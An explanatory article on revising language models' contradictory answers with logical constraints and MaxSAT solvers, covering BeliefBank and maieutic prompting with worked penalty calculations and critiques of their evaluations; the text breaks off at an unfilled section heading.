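# Revising a Language Model's Answers to Satisfy Logical Relations Among Them

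## Contradictory answers and their revision by a solver

A language model answers questions one at a time, so its answers to related questions can contradict each other. Since 2021, researchers have built systems that address this problem without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. These systems collect a batch of answers, find the logical relations among them, and change some answers to make the batch more consistent. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) give an example of such a contradiction in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. The question-answering model Macaw answers yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

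Macaw was a strong system for its day. Tafjord and Clark (2021) reported in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with MACAW* that its 11-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model about sixteen times larger, by more than ten percentage points on 300 challenge questions.

Much newer models fail in similar ways. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of five questions each: a base question and four rewordings whose correct answers follow from the base answer. One rewording might add a double negation, and another might replace "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. In 38.6% of families, it answered the base question correctly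 but missed at least one rewording. The larger GPT-5.4 had the same base accuracy and got all five right in 86.6% of families. o4-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, did so in 96.9%.

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%, because GPT-5.4's large gain on nested negations (50% to 94%) was offset by a drop on questions about "all" and "some" (92% to 20%). The drop came from 119 wrong answers of "Cannot be determined". An abstention doesn't contradict any other answer, so the family score somewhat overstates how often GPT-5.4's answers contradict each other.

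Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used a blunter test. They asked questions such as what the capital of Spain is, then what is *not* the capital of Spain, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to both. Where the original answer was correct, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated it in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Ignorance does not explain the repetition, which became more common across six open-source models as confidence in the original answer rose. Questions about what something is not are odd, and Gu and Chen's questions come from templates, so neither figure measures how often a model's answers contradict each other in ordinary use.

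### Beliefs and relations

In this literature, a *belief* is a statement that a model labels true or false when asked, together with a *confidence*. The term implies nothing about the model's inner states. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the first of these systems for a language model, writes a belief as a sentence, a label and a number between 0 and 1, for instance "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The number usually comes from the probability that the model gives to its answer. Answers with confidence 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten, and the arithmetic below shows why this matters. The *base model* is the model whose answers the system revises.

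The two most important relations between statements here are entailment and contradiction. One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two statements *contradict* each other if they cannot both be true. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both relations with three sentences about a man called John. "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", but the second does not entail the first, since John could be driving. "John is traveling to Berlin" contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", and a contradiction holds in either order.

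A *natural language inference* (NLI) model detects such relations automatically. It takes an ordered pair of sentences and gives a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neither. These models also make mistakes. The one that Li and colleagues tried on the John example got both of those relations right but did not detect that the train sentence contradicts the lunch sentence.

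A *constraint* is a relation written as a condition on truth values, usually with a penalty for breaking it. In the sparrow example, Macaw's three answers can't all be true, but any two of them can. For a constraint to link just two statements, the rule itself must include the general claim about birds: if X is a bird, then X has feet. When X is a sparrow, the rule connects "a sparrow is a bird" to "a sparrow has feet".

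### The common procedure

Most of the systems follow the same basic steps. They ask the base model a batch of questions and record each answer with its confidence. If the questions are open-ended, they may keep several candidate answers to each and add a condition that exactly one of them is true. They then turn each question and answer into a statement, because an NLI model expects sentences. For example, "Does a sparrow have feet? No" becomes "A sparrow does not have feet."

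The system then needs logical relations among the answers. Kassner and colleagues took theirs from a collection of rules that people had checked, and Mitchell and colleagues had an NLI model estimate them at run time. Each relation has a weight, which is the penalty for violating it. Each answer also has a weight, based on the model's confidence in it, which is the penalty for changing it. A *solver*, which is ordinary optimisation software with no language model inside, looks for the set of truth values with the lowest total penalty. The system then answers each question from that set. A change from the base model's answer is called a *flip*, which is good if it corrects an error and bad if it creates one.

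The solver revises the base model's answers because its objective penalizes changing them as well as violating the relations. If it penalized only violations, the solver could return any consistent set of answers, however different from the model's.

### Weighted MaxSAT, worked through

The optimisation problem has a name, *weighted MaxSAT* (short for maximum satisfiability). The input is a list of conditions, each with a weight. Each condition is a clause: one or more statements or negated statements joined by "or". The task is to choose true or false for every statement so that the broken clauses have the smallest total weight:

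cost = sum of the weights of all clauses that the chosen truth values make false

An "if" rule is easy to write in this form. "If a sparrow is a bird, then a sparrow has feet" becomes "a sparrow is not a bird, or a sparrow has feet", which is false only when a sparrow is a bird and has no feet.

Suppose the base model answers yes to "A sparrow is a bird" with confidence 0.95 and no to "A sparrow has feet" with confidence 0.60, and the rule has weight 0.8. (The numbers are invented; the answers are Macaw's.) The solver then has three clauses:

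- "a sparrow is a bird", weight 0.95
- "a sparrow does not have feet", weight 0.60
- "a sparrow is not a bird, or a sparrow has feet", weight 0.8

Two statements allow four combinations.

| A sparrow is a bird | A sparrow has feet | What breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the rule | 0.80 |
| yes | yes | the answer about feet | 0.60 |
| no | no | the answer about being a bird | 0.95 |
| no | yes | both answers | 1.55 |

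Keeping both answers has a total penalty of 0.80. Changing the answer about the sparrow's feet from no to yes has a total penalty of 0.60, the lowest in the table, so the solver correctly makes that change.

If the rule's weight is lowered to 0.5, only the top row changes, from 0.80 to 0.50. That row now has the lowest penalty, so the contradiction remains. With one rule and two answers, the solver changes an answer only if the rule weighs more than the less confident answer. The outcome is harder to predict in larger batches, because one answer may appear in dozens of rules whose penalties add up. Tables also become impractical, since thirty statements allow more than a billion combinations. The systems therefore use dedicated programs such as Z3, used by Kassner and colleagues, or RC2, used by Mitchell and colleagues.

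The arithmetic combines confidences from a language model, such as 0.60, with rule weights from elsewhere, such as 0.8, and there is no reason to expect the two scales to match. Designers therefore multiply one side by a factor tuned on questions with known answers. The choice of factor can change the result. Multiplying both confidences by 1.5 raises the penalty for flipping the answer about feet to 0.90, which exceeds the 0.80 penalty for breaking the rule, so the solver again concludes that the sparrow has no feet.

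### Why a flip should help, and when it does not

If the rule that birds have feet is true, the answers "bird" and "no feet" cannot both be right. The system can therefore detect an error without looking up any correct answers. It then uses the model's confidence in each answer to guess which one is wrong.

A short calculation shows how good the guess can be. Take the confidences at face value, as probabilities, and treat the two answers as independent. Before anyone consults the rule, the chance that a sparrow has feet is 0.40. There are four possibilities:

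- bird with feet: 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38
- bird without feet: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57
- not a bird, with feet: 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02
- not a bird, without feet: 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

The rule excludes the case in which the sparrow is a bird without feet. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.43, and those in which the sparrow has feet contribute 0.40, so the probability that it has feet rises to 0.40 / 0.43, or 93%. This assumes that the model's confidences are accurate probabilities and that the rule is true.

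For a penguin, the base model correctly answers yes to "A penguin is a bird" (0.95) and no to "A penguin can fly" (0.60). The rule "if X is a bird, then X can fly" again has weight 0.8, but it is false as a claim about all birds. The table is the same as for the sparrow: 0.80 for leaving both answers unchanged, 0.60 for changing the answer about flying, and 0.95 for changing the answer about being a bird. The solver therefore changes the correct answer about flying to an incorrect one. It cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives only the weights and the logical form of the clauses, which are the same for penguins and sparrows.

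Soft weights give exceptions some protection. If the base model had denied with confidence 0.90 that penguins fly, flipping that answer would have carried a larger penalty than breaking the rule, so the solver would have kept the answer. Kassner and colleagues give their rules finite weights and acknowledge that the rules need not hold for every entity. But this protection depends on the base model being confident about the unusual cases, which is a demanding condition. Their system made an incorrect flip of this general kind, changing a correct "a rat is not a cat" into its opposite.

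### The consistency score

To measure how well a set of answers fits together, Kassner and colleagues adapted a quantity that Li and colleagues call conditional violation and write as τ (tau). A rule is *applicable* if the system believes its condition, and *violated* if the system believes the condition but not the conclusion. Then

τ = number of violated rules / number of applicable rules

and the consistency score is 1 − τ: among rules whose condition the system believes, the share whose conclusion it also believes. Leaving out the inapplicable rules matters. A rule about fish is trivially satisfied by anything that is not a fish, and a few thousand of those would push almost any model close to 100%.

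Li and colleagues originally counted groups of examples, and a group failed if any rule was broken. Kassner and colleagues count individual rules. A group with ten applicable rules and one violation therefore fails by the older count but scores 0.9 by the newer one, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

The consistency score does not measure whether the answers are true. Suppose a model is asked about a penguin, and the rules are that birds have feathers, have wings, lay eggs and can fly. The base model correctly answers that the penguin is a bird, has feathers, has wings, lays eggs and cannot fly. Its accuracy is 5/5, but its consistency is 3/4 because the answers violate the rule about flight. If the solver then changes the answer about flight to yes, consistency improves to 4/4 while accuracy drops to 4/5.

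A solver can also avoid violating rules by denying that the penguin is a bird, since the rules about birds then no longer apply. A system that denied everything would never break a rule of this sort. Kassner and colleagues discourage such solutions by adding weaker rules that run backwards, for example from having a tail to being one of the animals known to have tails. A solver then incurs a penalty if it accepts that something has a tail but denies that it is any of those animals.

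### Older relatives

The idea of making a program's beliefs consistent is much older than language models. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes programs that store a justification with each belief. When a belief changes, the program uses these justifications to re-evaluate every belief that depended on it. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions responsible. A language model doesn't store such justifications with its answers. It provides a confidence score for each answer but no reasons that a program could check, so newer systems use the scores as weights to choose which answers to revise.

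Statistical methods introduced the weighing of confidence against constraints. In 2004 Roth and Yih, in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, used some classifiers to label names in a sentence as people, places or organisations, and others to label the relations between those names. If one name "lives in" another, the first should be a person and the second a place, but the classifiers worked separately and 5% to 25% of their predictions were incoherent in this sense. Roth and Yih penalised both departures from the classifiers' predictions and broken constraints, then minimised the total penalty by integer linear programming, a standard method for optimising over yes-or-no choices. The incoherence disappeared and accuracy improved, with no retraining. They set the penalty for a broken constraint so high that no confidence could outweigh it, which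 suits "only people live in places" but not "birds fly", which has exceptions. Pujara, Miao and colleagues, in *Knowledge Graph Identification* (2013), used softer rules to clean up facts that a program had extracted from the web. The program had labelled Kyrgyzstan both a country and a bird. The rules made those labels exclusive, and "country" won because the program had also extracted, with high confidence, a capital city, Bishkek. Kassner and colleagues call this a close analogy to their own task, with a language model's answers in place of the extracted facts.

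### Voting and training

Two other techniques are called consistency. In majority voting, a system puts one question to the model several times and keeps the most common answer. This removes some random variation, but it never compares answers to different questions. If Macaw answers "no" in seven of ten attempts when asked whether sparrows have feet, the vote returns "no" regardless of Macaw's answer about birds.

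The other technique is to train the model until its answers agree. Li and colleagues did this with NLI models. One of their rules is that if sentence P contradicts sentence H, then H contradicts P. Their BERT-based model (BERT is a language model from 2018) broke it badly: when it labelled a pair a contradiction in one order, it gave the reversed pair some other label about 60% of the time. They turned the rule into a penalty to be minimised during training,

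penalty = | log c(P,H) − log c(H,P) |

where c is the probability that the model gives to "contradiction". The penalty is zero when both orders get the same probability, and computing it takes no correct labels, only pairs of sentences. Training with penalties like this one removed most of the inconsistency. A model trained on 1% of the labelled examples plus the penalties broke the rules much less often than a standard model trained on all of them.

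Li and colleagues aimed to keep accuracy steady and did, and Kassner and colleagues, reviewing the training-based work, found that it improved accuracy slightly or not at all. They also object that retraining needs expensive data and may harm the model's performance on unrelated tasks. Revision avoids both problems, and the same solver can be used with a model that its users cannot retrain. However, it requires extra computation on every batch, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and it repairs only the answers that pass through it, so Macaw still answers that a sparrow has no feet when asked without the solver.

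## BeliefBank: stored answers corrected by given rules

BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues presented at EMNLP in November 2021, adds a store of answers to a language model without changing the model's weights. The model is the 770-million-parameter version of Macaw, which is smaller than the 11-billion-parameter version that beat GPT-3. Each question asks whether a simple statement about an animal or a plant, such as "a swallow has gills", is true, and Macaw answers yes or no. The system saves the statement, the answer and Macaw's confidence, and can later change the answer if it clashes with answers to other questions.

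A weighted MaxSAT solver flips saved answers in the store, and a second mechanism, called feedback, copies a few saved answers into the prompt for the next question. Beforehand, people collected and checked the rules that define a clash, without using Macaw to select them.

### Collecting, revising and reusing answers

Macaw chooses only between yes and no here, and the system needs a confidence for its choice. Tafjord and Clark describe how Macaw scores a list of options. The software forces the model to produce each option and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The scores depend heavily on how the question is asked. In their example, which asks for the largest animal in the world, "whale" scores 0.007 and "elephant" 0.005 when the prompt lists no options. When the prompt lists mouse, whale and elephant as the choices, "whale" scores 0.999. A very high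 confidence can therefore reflect a short list of options as well as strong evidence, and the solver uses such confidences as penalties.

Kassner and colleagues split the questions into ten equal batches. After each batch, the solver Z3 runs over all the answers collected so far, and the system updates any that have changed. In the version without feedback, each run starts again from Macaw's original answers, so a later run can undo an earlier bad flip.

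Feedback adds statements to a question before Macaw answers it. When Kassner and colleagues asked whether swallows have gills, Macaw answered yes, but it answered no when they put "Swallows are not fish" before the same question. The full system always adds three such statements, a number they settled on by trial. They compared two ways of choosing the statements.

On-topic feedback, the simpler method, randomly selects three saved answers about the same animal. Relevant feedback uses the rules to find saved answers that the new one might contradict. Suppose the next question is whether a poodle is an animal. The system works out that a "no" from Macaw would conflict strongly with the saved answers "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal". It also checks which saved answers would conflict with a "yes", then adds the three with the strongest conflicts across both cases to the prompt.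 If it finds no conflicts, it uses a random saved answer about poodles. The procedure does not check whether the chosen statements are true.

When both mechanisms run together, the feedback in Macaw's prompt comes from the store after the solver has revised it, and the solver then works on the answers Macaw gives to that prompt.

### The rules

Most of the rules come from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday facts stored as triples such as "dog, HasA, tail". Kassner and colleagues picked 121 general concepts that appear in it more than 100 times, leaving out ambiguous words like "bat". They took the triples about what kind of thing each concept is, what it has, what it is made of or part of, what properties it has and what it can do. They used a template to turn each triple into a rule, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". People then filtered the rules for factual correctness,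 which left 1,836.

Another 776 rules state that two kinds exclude each other. ConceptNet and WordNet (a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree of kinds) both group similar kinds under a common parent. The researchers assumed that nothing belongs to two kinds with the same parent, which they acknowledge is an approximation. They found 388 pairs and wrote each as two rules, one in each direction (a bird is not a fish, and a fish is not a bird). This brings the total to 2,612 rules.

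A solver could satisfy all 2,612 rules at once by labelling every statement false, and only the penalties for overriding Macaw would count against this. The weaker backward rules, such as the one from having a tail to being one of the tailed animals, were included for this reason. A solver that denies that a poodle is a dog must break that rule, label the poodle as some other tailed animal, or also deny that it has a tail and incur a second penalty.

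The backward rules penalise the solver for denying what kind of animal something is while keeping all its properties, a shortcut that changes fewer answers than labelling everything false. Labelling everything false also satisfies these rules, since nothing then has a tail, so Macaw's confidence in its true answers has to prevent it.

The weights are crude. One number covers all the forward and exclusion rules, so "dogs have tails" counts as much as "no bird is a fish", though the first has far more exceptions. A second number covers all the backward rules. The researchers tried a grid of values on 1,072 labelled facts about seven animals and plants, kept separate from the test, and chose the pair that gave the highest accuracy. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft that they later replaced, used finer weights,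 for which three paid workers judged whether each rule held always, usually, sometimes, rarely or never.

### Results

The test set has 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, or roughly 147 for each. False statements greatly outnumber true ones, so a system that said no to everything would get a high percentage right. Kassner and colleagues therefore measure accuracy by F1 on the true statements. F1 combines *precision*, the share of yes answers that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true statements that get a yes:

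F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that always said no would score zero.

| Configuration | F1 after batch 1 | F1 after batch 10 | Consistency after batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.2 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| On-topic feedback | 69.2 | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant feedback | 69.2 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 72.4 | 86.6 | 97.0 |

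The solver adds only about three points after the first batch, but 16.5 by the end. A rule can reveal a contradiction only when the store has answers to both statements the rule connects, and few rules meet that condition when only a tenth of the questions have been asked. The method therefore needs many related questions about the same thing, and this test has unusually many.

Feedback partly compensates for having few stored answers. After four batches, the solver with feedback scored 82.1 and the solver alone scored 78.3. By the tenth batch, the difference had shrunk to 0.8 points, and the solver alone was achieving most of the available gain without any change to the prompts.

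Accuracy and consistency often did not change together. On-topic feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. Choosing the feedback statements by relevance then added almost nine points of consistency but only 1.7 points of F1. With the solver alone, consistency fell from 98.2% after the first batch to 96.0% after the last, while F1 rose by 13.5 points. The 96% is mainly a check that the solver works, because the score uses the same rules as the solver. It stays below 100% because some violations carry a smaller penalty than the answer flips that would remove them.

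### Why Macaw's errors were easy to fix

In this test, Macaw erred mostly by accepting false statements. Its recall was about 98% and its precision about 54%, so for every 100 true statements, it accepted 98, along with about 83 false ones. Some of the false ones were bizarre, such as "a poodle is a bathroom".

A solver can correct many errors like these. Macaw accepts nearly all the true statements about a pine, and rules connect many of them. For example, the rule that trees are plants connects "a pine is a tree" to "a pine is a plant". A false statement that Macaw accepts usually has fewer rules supporting it and may conflict with several true ones, so rejecting it usually incurs a smaller penalty. If recall had stayed at 98%, the solver's final F1 of 85.8 would imply a precision of about 76%, or about 30 false statements accepted per 100 true ones instead of 83.

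Most of the rules apply only when the system accepts their condition. If a model had the opposite fault and wrongly denied many true statements, most of the rules would not apply, and the solver would have much less information for correcting its answers. Kassner and colleagues make a similar point in the draft, crediting the improvement to Macaw having started with enough right answers to steer the solver in the right direction.

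### The pine and the rat

Macaw's answers included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". An exclusion rule forbids this combination, and the solver correctly dropped "vertebrate". The solver can do this even when the wrong answer has higher confidence than the right one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Macaw accepts "a pine is a tree" with confidence 0.95, "a pine is a plant" with 0.70 and "a pine is a vertebrate" with 0.90. Suppose also that each rule has a weight of 0.80, and that the exclusion counts twice because the system writes it in both directions.

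| Choice | What it costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all three answers | both exclusion rules | 1.60 |
| Deny "vertebrate" | that answer | 0.90 |
| Deny "plant" | that answer, and the rule that trees are plants | 1.50 |
| Deny "plant" and "tree" | both answers | 1.65 |

If the solver had only the two conflicting answers, it would reject the less confident one, that a pine is a plant. The answer about trees changes the result, because rejecting "plant" would then break another rule. Kassner and colleagues say that numerous rules like this one supported "plant" in the real case.

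Penalties added up in the same way to cause the error about the rat. Macaw correctly said that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed the answer. The store also held the beliefs that rats catch mice, have tails and have fur, and several rules weakly linked properties like these to being a cat. The backward rules supply links of this kind, from a property to a kind of animal. They are meant to keep the solver from denying too many statements, but they can also cause it to accept a false one.

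Macaw had also correctly answered that a rat is not a feline, and a rule stated that cats are felines. This should have blocked the flip, but the rule had a finite weight, and enough small penalties can exceed any finite weight. Suppose Macaw answers no to "cat" with confidence 0.7 and to "feline" with confidence 0.9, and the feline rule weighs 0.8. Suppose also that six backward rules weigh 0.3 each, and that a cat is the only animal on their lists that could satisfy them. Leaving the answers alone breaks all six backward rules, for a total penalty of 1.8. Calling the rat a cat but not a feline carries a penalty of 0.7 for the flip and 0.8 for breaking the feline rule, for a total of 1.5. Calling it both a cat and a feline carries a penalty of 0.7 plus 0.9, or 1.6. The solver therefore labels the rat a cat but not a feline. With only four backward rules, the penalty for leaving the answers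 alone would be 1.2, so the solver would not change them.

The sum treats the clues as separate evidence, but they are correlated. Most furry animals have tails, so once we know that a rat has fur, its tail adds very little evidence about whether it is a cat. Raising the weight of the feline rule would fix this case, but Kassner and colleagues concede that the results generally remain sensitive to the number and weights of the rules, even after automatic tuning.

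### What feedback does

It is less obvious why feedback should help, since the statements in the prompt came from Macaw itself. Kassner and colleagues speculate that the extra text may direct the model towards relevant facts. It may also clarify what a word means. For example, "a swallow has wings" indicates that "swallow" refers to the bird. The draft notes that there is a fish called the black swallower, which might explain why Macaw called a swallow a fish.

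Most of the gain from on-topic feedback seems to come from statements about the right animal. The draft suggests a more deflating explanation, that any text containing "not" might make Macaw more cautious, since most of the saved beliefs are negative and Macaw's usual fault is to say yes too often. A control in the final paper counts against this as the main explanation. The researchers filled the prompt with random beliefs about *other* animals and plants, which presumably also included plenty of negatives. F1 ended at about 72, which they regard as no real difference from Macaw alone, whereas on-topic feedback reached 77.8.

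Tafjord and Clark had already tried something close to feedback with Macaw. In small tests, they had the model write an explanation along with its answer, then gave the explanation back as input. Accuracy barely changed, and the model seemed to become more confident in wrong answers it had been unsure about. A model's explanation of its answer tends to support that answer, whereas BeliefBank supplies answers to separate questions, some of which may be evidence against the original answer.

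The quality of those answers matters. In another test, Kassner and colleagues collected Macaw's raw answers to every question, then asked each question again with the relevant answers from the whole set as context. F1 was 74.5, compared with 79.5 when relevant feedback was given batch by batch. Re-asking drew on far more answers, but they were all uncorrected, and nearly half of Macaw's raw yes answers were wrong. In the batch version, feedback improves some answers, which then become context for later ones.

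Feedback can also introduce errors. An early wrong answer, "a poodle is not a mammal", later appeared in the prompt for "a poodle is a dog" and changed Macaw's answer from a correct yes to a no. Results with feedback therefore depend on the order of the questions.

### Labels inferred from the same rules

The main result is that a more consistent set of answers was also more accurate, but the significance of this depends on how the test labels were produced. For each animal or plant, people labelled only the statements that no forward rule could derive from another statement. The researchers then inferred further labels by applying the implications and exclusions. For example, if someone marked "a poodle is a dog" as true, the rules would imply that a poodle has a tail and is not a bird. Kassner and colleagues call the resulting labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions. Mitchell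 and colleagues, who later used the same dataset, describe its gold standard as synthesized.

So the rules that the solver enforces also produced some of the answers used to grade it. In the penguin example, if the collection had included the rule that birds can fly, and a person had marked "a penguin is a bird" as true, the procedure would have labeled "a penguin can fly" true as well. Macaw's correct "no" would then have counted as an error, and the solver's mistaken change to "yes" as a correction.

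The problem affects all the inferred labels, not only those for exceptions to the rules. These labels were derived from the human labels and the rules, so any set of answers that matches the human labels and obeys all the rules will also be scored as accurate on every inferred label. Tuning may add to the problem, because the researchers chose the rule weights to maximise accuracy on a separate part of the same dataset. If the labels there were produced the same way, the tuning would favour relying on the rules even where they are wrong.

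This doesn't make the whole gain an artefact. The solver has no access to the human labels. It starts from Macaw's answers, nearly half of whose yeses are wrong, and must choose which side of each conflict to give up, so it could easily have settled on a consistent set of false answers. Many of the rules are also true of the animals in question, and the labels inferred from those rules are then true too. On-topic feedback gained its 8.5 points without using any rules, since the system picked three statements at random and Macaw answered with them as context. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that stored answers can improve later ones, although consistency didn't change.

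A better test of the solver would score the human-labelled statements separately. Kassner and colleagues report a single F1 for all the statements, and they don't say how many of the 12,525 labels came from people rather than from the rules.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. When Mitchell and colleagues ran the same version of Macaw on the released data in 2022, it scored 83.1 before any correction, compared with 69.3 in the BeliefBank study. The given rules raised the score to 86.2, a gain of about three points, and relations inferred by an NLI model raised it further. The two studies' final scores with the given rules are within half a point of each other, so one gain is about three points and the other more than sixteen almost entirely because Macaw's starting scores differed.

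BeliefBank's rules come from outside Macaw, so the inconsistencies the solver removes may not be contradictions among Macaw's own answers. In the sparrow example, the three answers did contradict one another, because one of them was that birds have feet. If Macaw answers that a swallow is both a bird and a fish, it breaks one of BeliefBank's rules, but as the draft points out, it contradicts itself only if it would also answer that nothing can be both. Checking this would require asking Macaw about the rules themselves, which the researchers left for later work.

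### Human corrections and the limits of the setting

Because the store consists of readable sentences, a person can correct it. In a brief test, Kassner and colleagues had someone fix all the wrong beliefs (about six on average) after the first batch, then ran the solver version to the end. Final F1 and consistency each rose by two points, not counting the improvement from the corrected beliefs themselves. Since the corrected answers stay fixed, the rules can use a few of them to improve many others.

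*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022) tests a related idea with the system TeachMe and a simulated teacher. Whenever TeachMe gets a training question wrong, the teacher supplies the key fact from a reference proof of the right answer. TeachMe saves the fact and can retrieve it for later questions. The researchers then measure its accuracy on unseen questions. Unlike BeliefBank's store, which comes almost entirely from the model, these facts come from a teacher who has the right answers.

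Kassner and colleagues describe their experiments as "controlled" and "restricted", with a small set of relations, entities and constraints. The questions and the rules use the same sentences, so the system can always match each answer to the rules that apply to it. Ordinary questions rarely match the wording of the rules so closely. In one exchange reported in the paper, Macaw's successive answers were that oxygen is colourless, that it is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. To detect these contradictions, a system would have to turn each answer into a statement, identify "the gas plants produce" as oxygen, and have a rule that a colourless gas is neither blue nor green.

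BeliefBank suggests using a model trained to detect entailment to match answers to rules. The rules could come from the base model, Macaw, through questions such as whether anything can be both an animal and a plant. That would avoid collecting them by hand, but the solver would then be correcting Macaw's answers with rules that Macaw might also have got wrong.

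## Maieutic prompting: weighing a tree of explanations

BeliefBank needs many related questions about the same thing and a set of human-checked rules, but most questions come with neither. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Qin and colleagues (2022) start from a single true-or-false question and have the base model write the related statements. They ask the model why the statement would be true and why it would be false, question the explanations in the same way, and then use a MaxSAT solver to choose the answer from the results. The name refers to Socrates, who questioned people until the contradictions in their views came out.

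The base model was text-davinci-001, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old. On Com2Sense, a set of commonsense questions, it was right 58.1% of the time when asked directly and 72.5% with the full method. Almost half of that gain depends on a separate NLI model.

### Explanations that do not hold up

In 2022, a common way to improve a model's answers was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes an explanation before it answers. Jung and colleagues read GPT-3's explanations for 100 commonsense questions and found that 41% did not lead to the answer. For example, when given the statement that smoke is not the source of fire, GPT-3 wrote that smoke is a result of fire but then concluded that the statement was false.

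In 33% of cases, GPT-3 gave a statement and its opposite the same label. For example, it labeled as true both the claim that one comes before zero and the claim that one comes after zero. In 35% of cases, it labeled its own explanation false when asked about it separately. For example, it answered that butterflies don't fly with three wings, and its explanation was that they have four. When asked separately whether they have four, it answered no, and its explanation was that they have two on each side.

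A single explanation of this quality is weak evidence. Jung and colleagues proposed collecting several, including contradictory ones, and using the solver to determine which to reject.

### Growing the tree

The system first prompts the model to explain why a statement is true and, separately, why it is false, whichever answer the model would have chosen. Given "War cannot have a tie? True, because", GPT-3 wrote that a war always has a victor and a loser. Given the same statement followed by "False, because", it wrote that many wars in history had no declared victor.

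Jung and colleagues expected that giving the model an answer to explain would produce explanations it would not otherwise write, and make them more specific. When they had GPT-3 write explanations without giving it an answer, accuracy on Com2Sense fell from 72.5% to 68.4%.

Each explanation then goes through a negation test. The system asks the model whether the explanation is true and whether its negation is true. The system forms the negation by adding a prefix such as "It is wrong to say that" or by having the model rewrite the sentence. The explanation passes if the model gives opposite answers, whether it judges the explanation itself true or false.

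In the slides *Maeutic Prompting*, co-author Welleck (2022) illustrates the test with the war example. GPT-3 accepted both that wars always have a victor and a loser and that they do not, so this explanation failed. The explanation about wars without a declared victor passed.

A branch stops growing when it reaches an explanation that passes. If an explanation fails, the system treats it as a new question and prompts the model to explain why it would be true and why it would be false. For example, GPT-3 generated a passing explanation for why "war always has a victor and a loser" would be false, which was that the loser is not always clear. In the main experiments, the tree stops growing after two levels. The system then prunes every branch that has not reached a passing explanation.

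The first level has three explanations for each answer, or six in all. If all six fail, the second level adds two for each of them, so a tree holds at most 18 explanations.

GPT-3's labels can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose it labeled "Butterflies have four wings" false and the negation of that statement true. The two labels would be opposite, so they would pass, and the solver would treat them as evidence.

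### Belief weights and link weights

The solver needs to know how firmly the model holds each statement. For an explanation E and its negation ¬E, Jung and colleagues define

belief weight = (p(T|E) − p(T|¬E)) / (p(T|E) + p(T|¬E))

where p(T|E) is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about E. The weight is zero if the model accepts E and its negation equally, and close to 1 if it accepts E and firmly rejects the negation. Only explanations at the ends of branches get a belief weight, because only these have passed the test.

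A second weight measures how strongly an explanation supports the answer it was written for. For a question Q and an answer A,

link weight = p(E|Q,A) / (p(E|Q,A) + p(E|Q,not A))

where p(E|Q,A) is the probability that the model writes E after seeing Q with answer A attached. (Jung and colleagues call this weight "consistency", which is different from the consistency score used for BeliefBank.) It applies to the rule that if E is true, then A is the right answer to Q.

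To illustrate the two weights, Jung and colleagues imagine asking a model whether Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars and getting the answer "False, because Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek." Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for the Star Trek statement and 0.2 for its negation. (All numbers here are invented.) The belief weight is 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.64. Suppose also that the model is four times as likely to write this sentence after "False, because" as after "True, because". The link weight is 4/5, or 0.80. The rule is that if Kirk is in Star Trek, he is not in Star Wars, so believing the explanation counts against the original statement.

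The tree might also contain a rival explanation, "True, because Captain Kirk commands a starship", with a belief weight of 0.70 and a link weight of 0.55. The solver compares the smallest total weight of constraints that must be violated to reach each answer.

| Kirk is part of Star Wars | What breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| no | the rule linking the starship to Star Wars | 0.55 |
| yes | the belief that Kirk is in Star Trek | 0.64 |

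The solver answers no, but the margin is narrow because of a rule that should not exist. Commanding a starship is little reason to place someone in Star Wars, but the formula gives a link weight of 0.5 to any explanation that is equally likely after both answers. An irrelevant explanation therefore gets half the maximum weight instead of none.

The table includes no penalty for changing the model's direct answer about Kirk because the question at the top of the tree has no belief weight. Its answer depends only on the explanations. BeliefBank's solver, by contrast, incurs a penalty for every Macaw answer it overrides.

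The belief formula also has a sign problem, because it gives a negative weight to a statement the model consistently rejects. Swapping the two probabilities above, for instance, would give a weight of −0.64. But the solver's condition for a rejected statement is already "E is false", so a negative weight on that condition would favour making E true, against the model's judgement. The method makes sense only if the solver uses the weight's absolute value.

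An earlier draft by Jung and colleagues divided p(T|E) alone by the same sum, so the weight was never negative, but rejected statements got too little weight. A rejected statement with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 would get a weight of only 0.18, and a firmer rejection would get even less.

### An NLI model in place of the link weights

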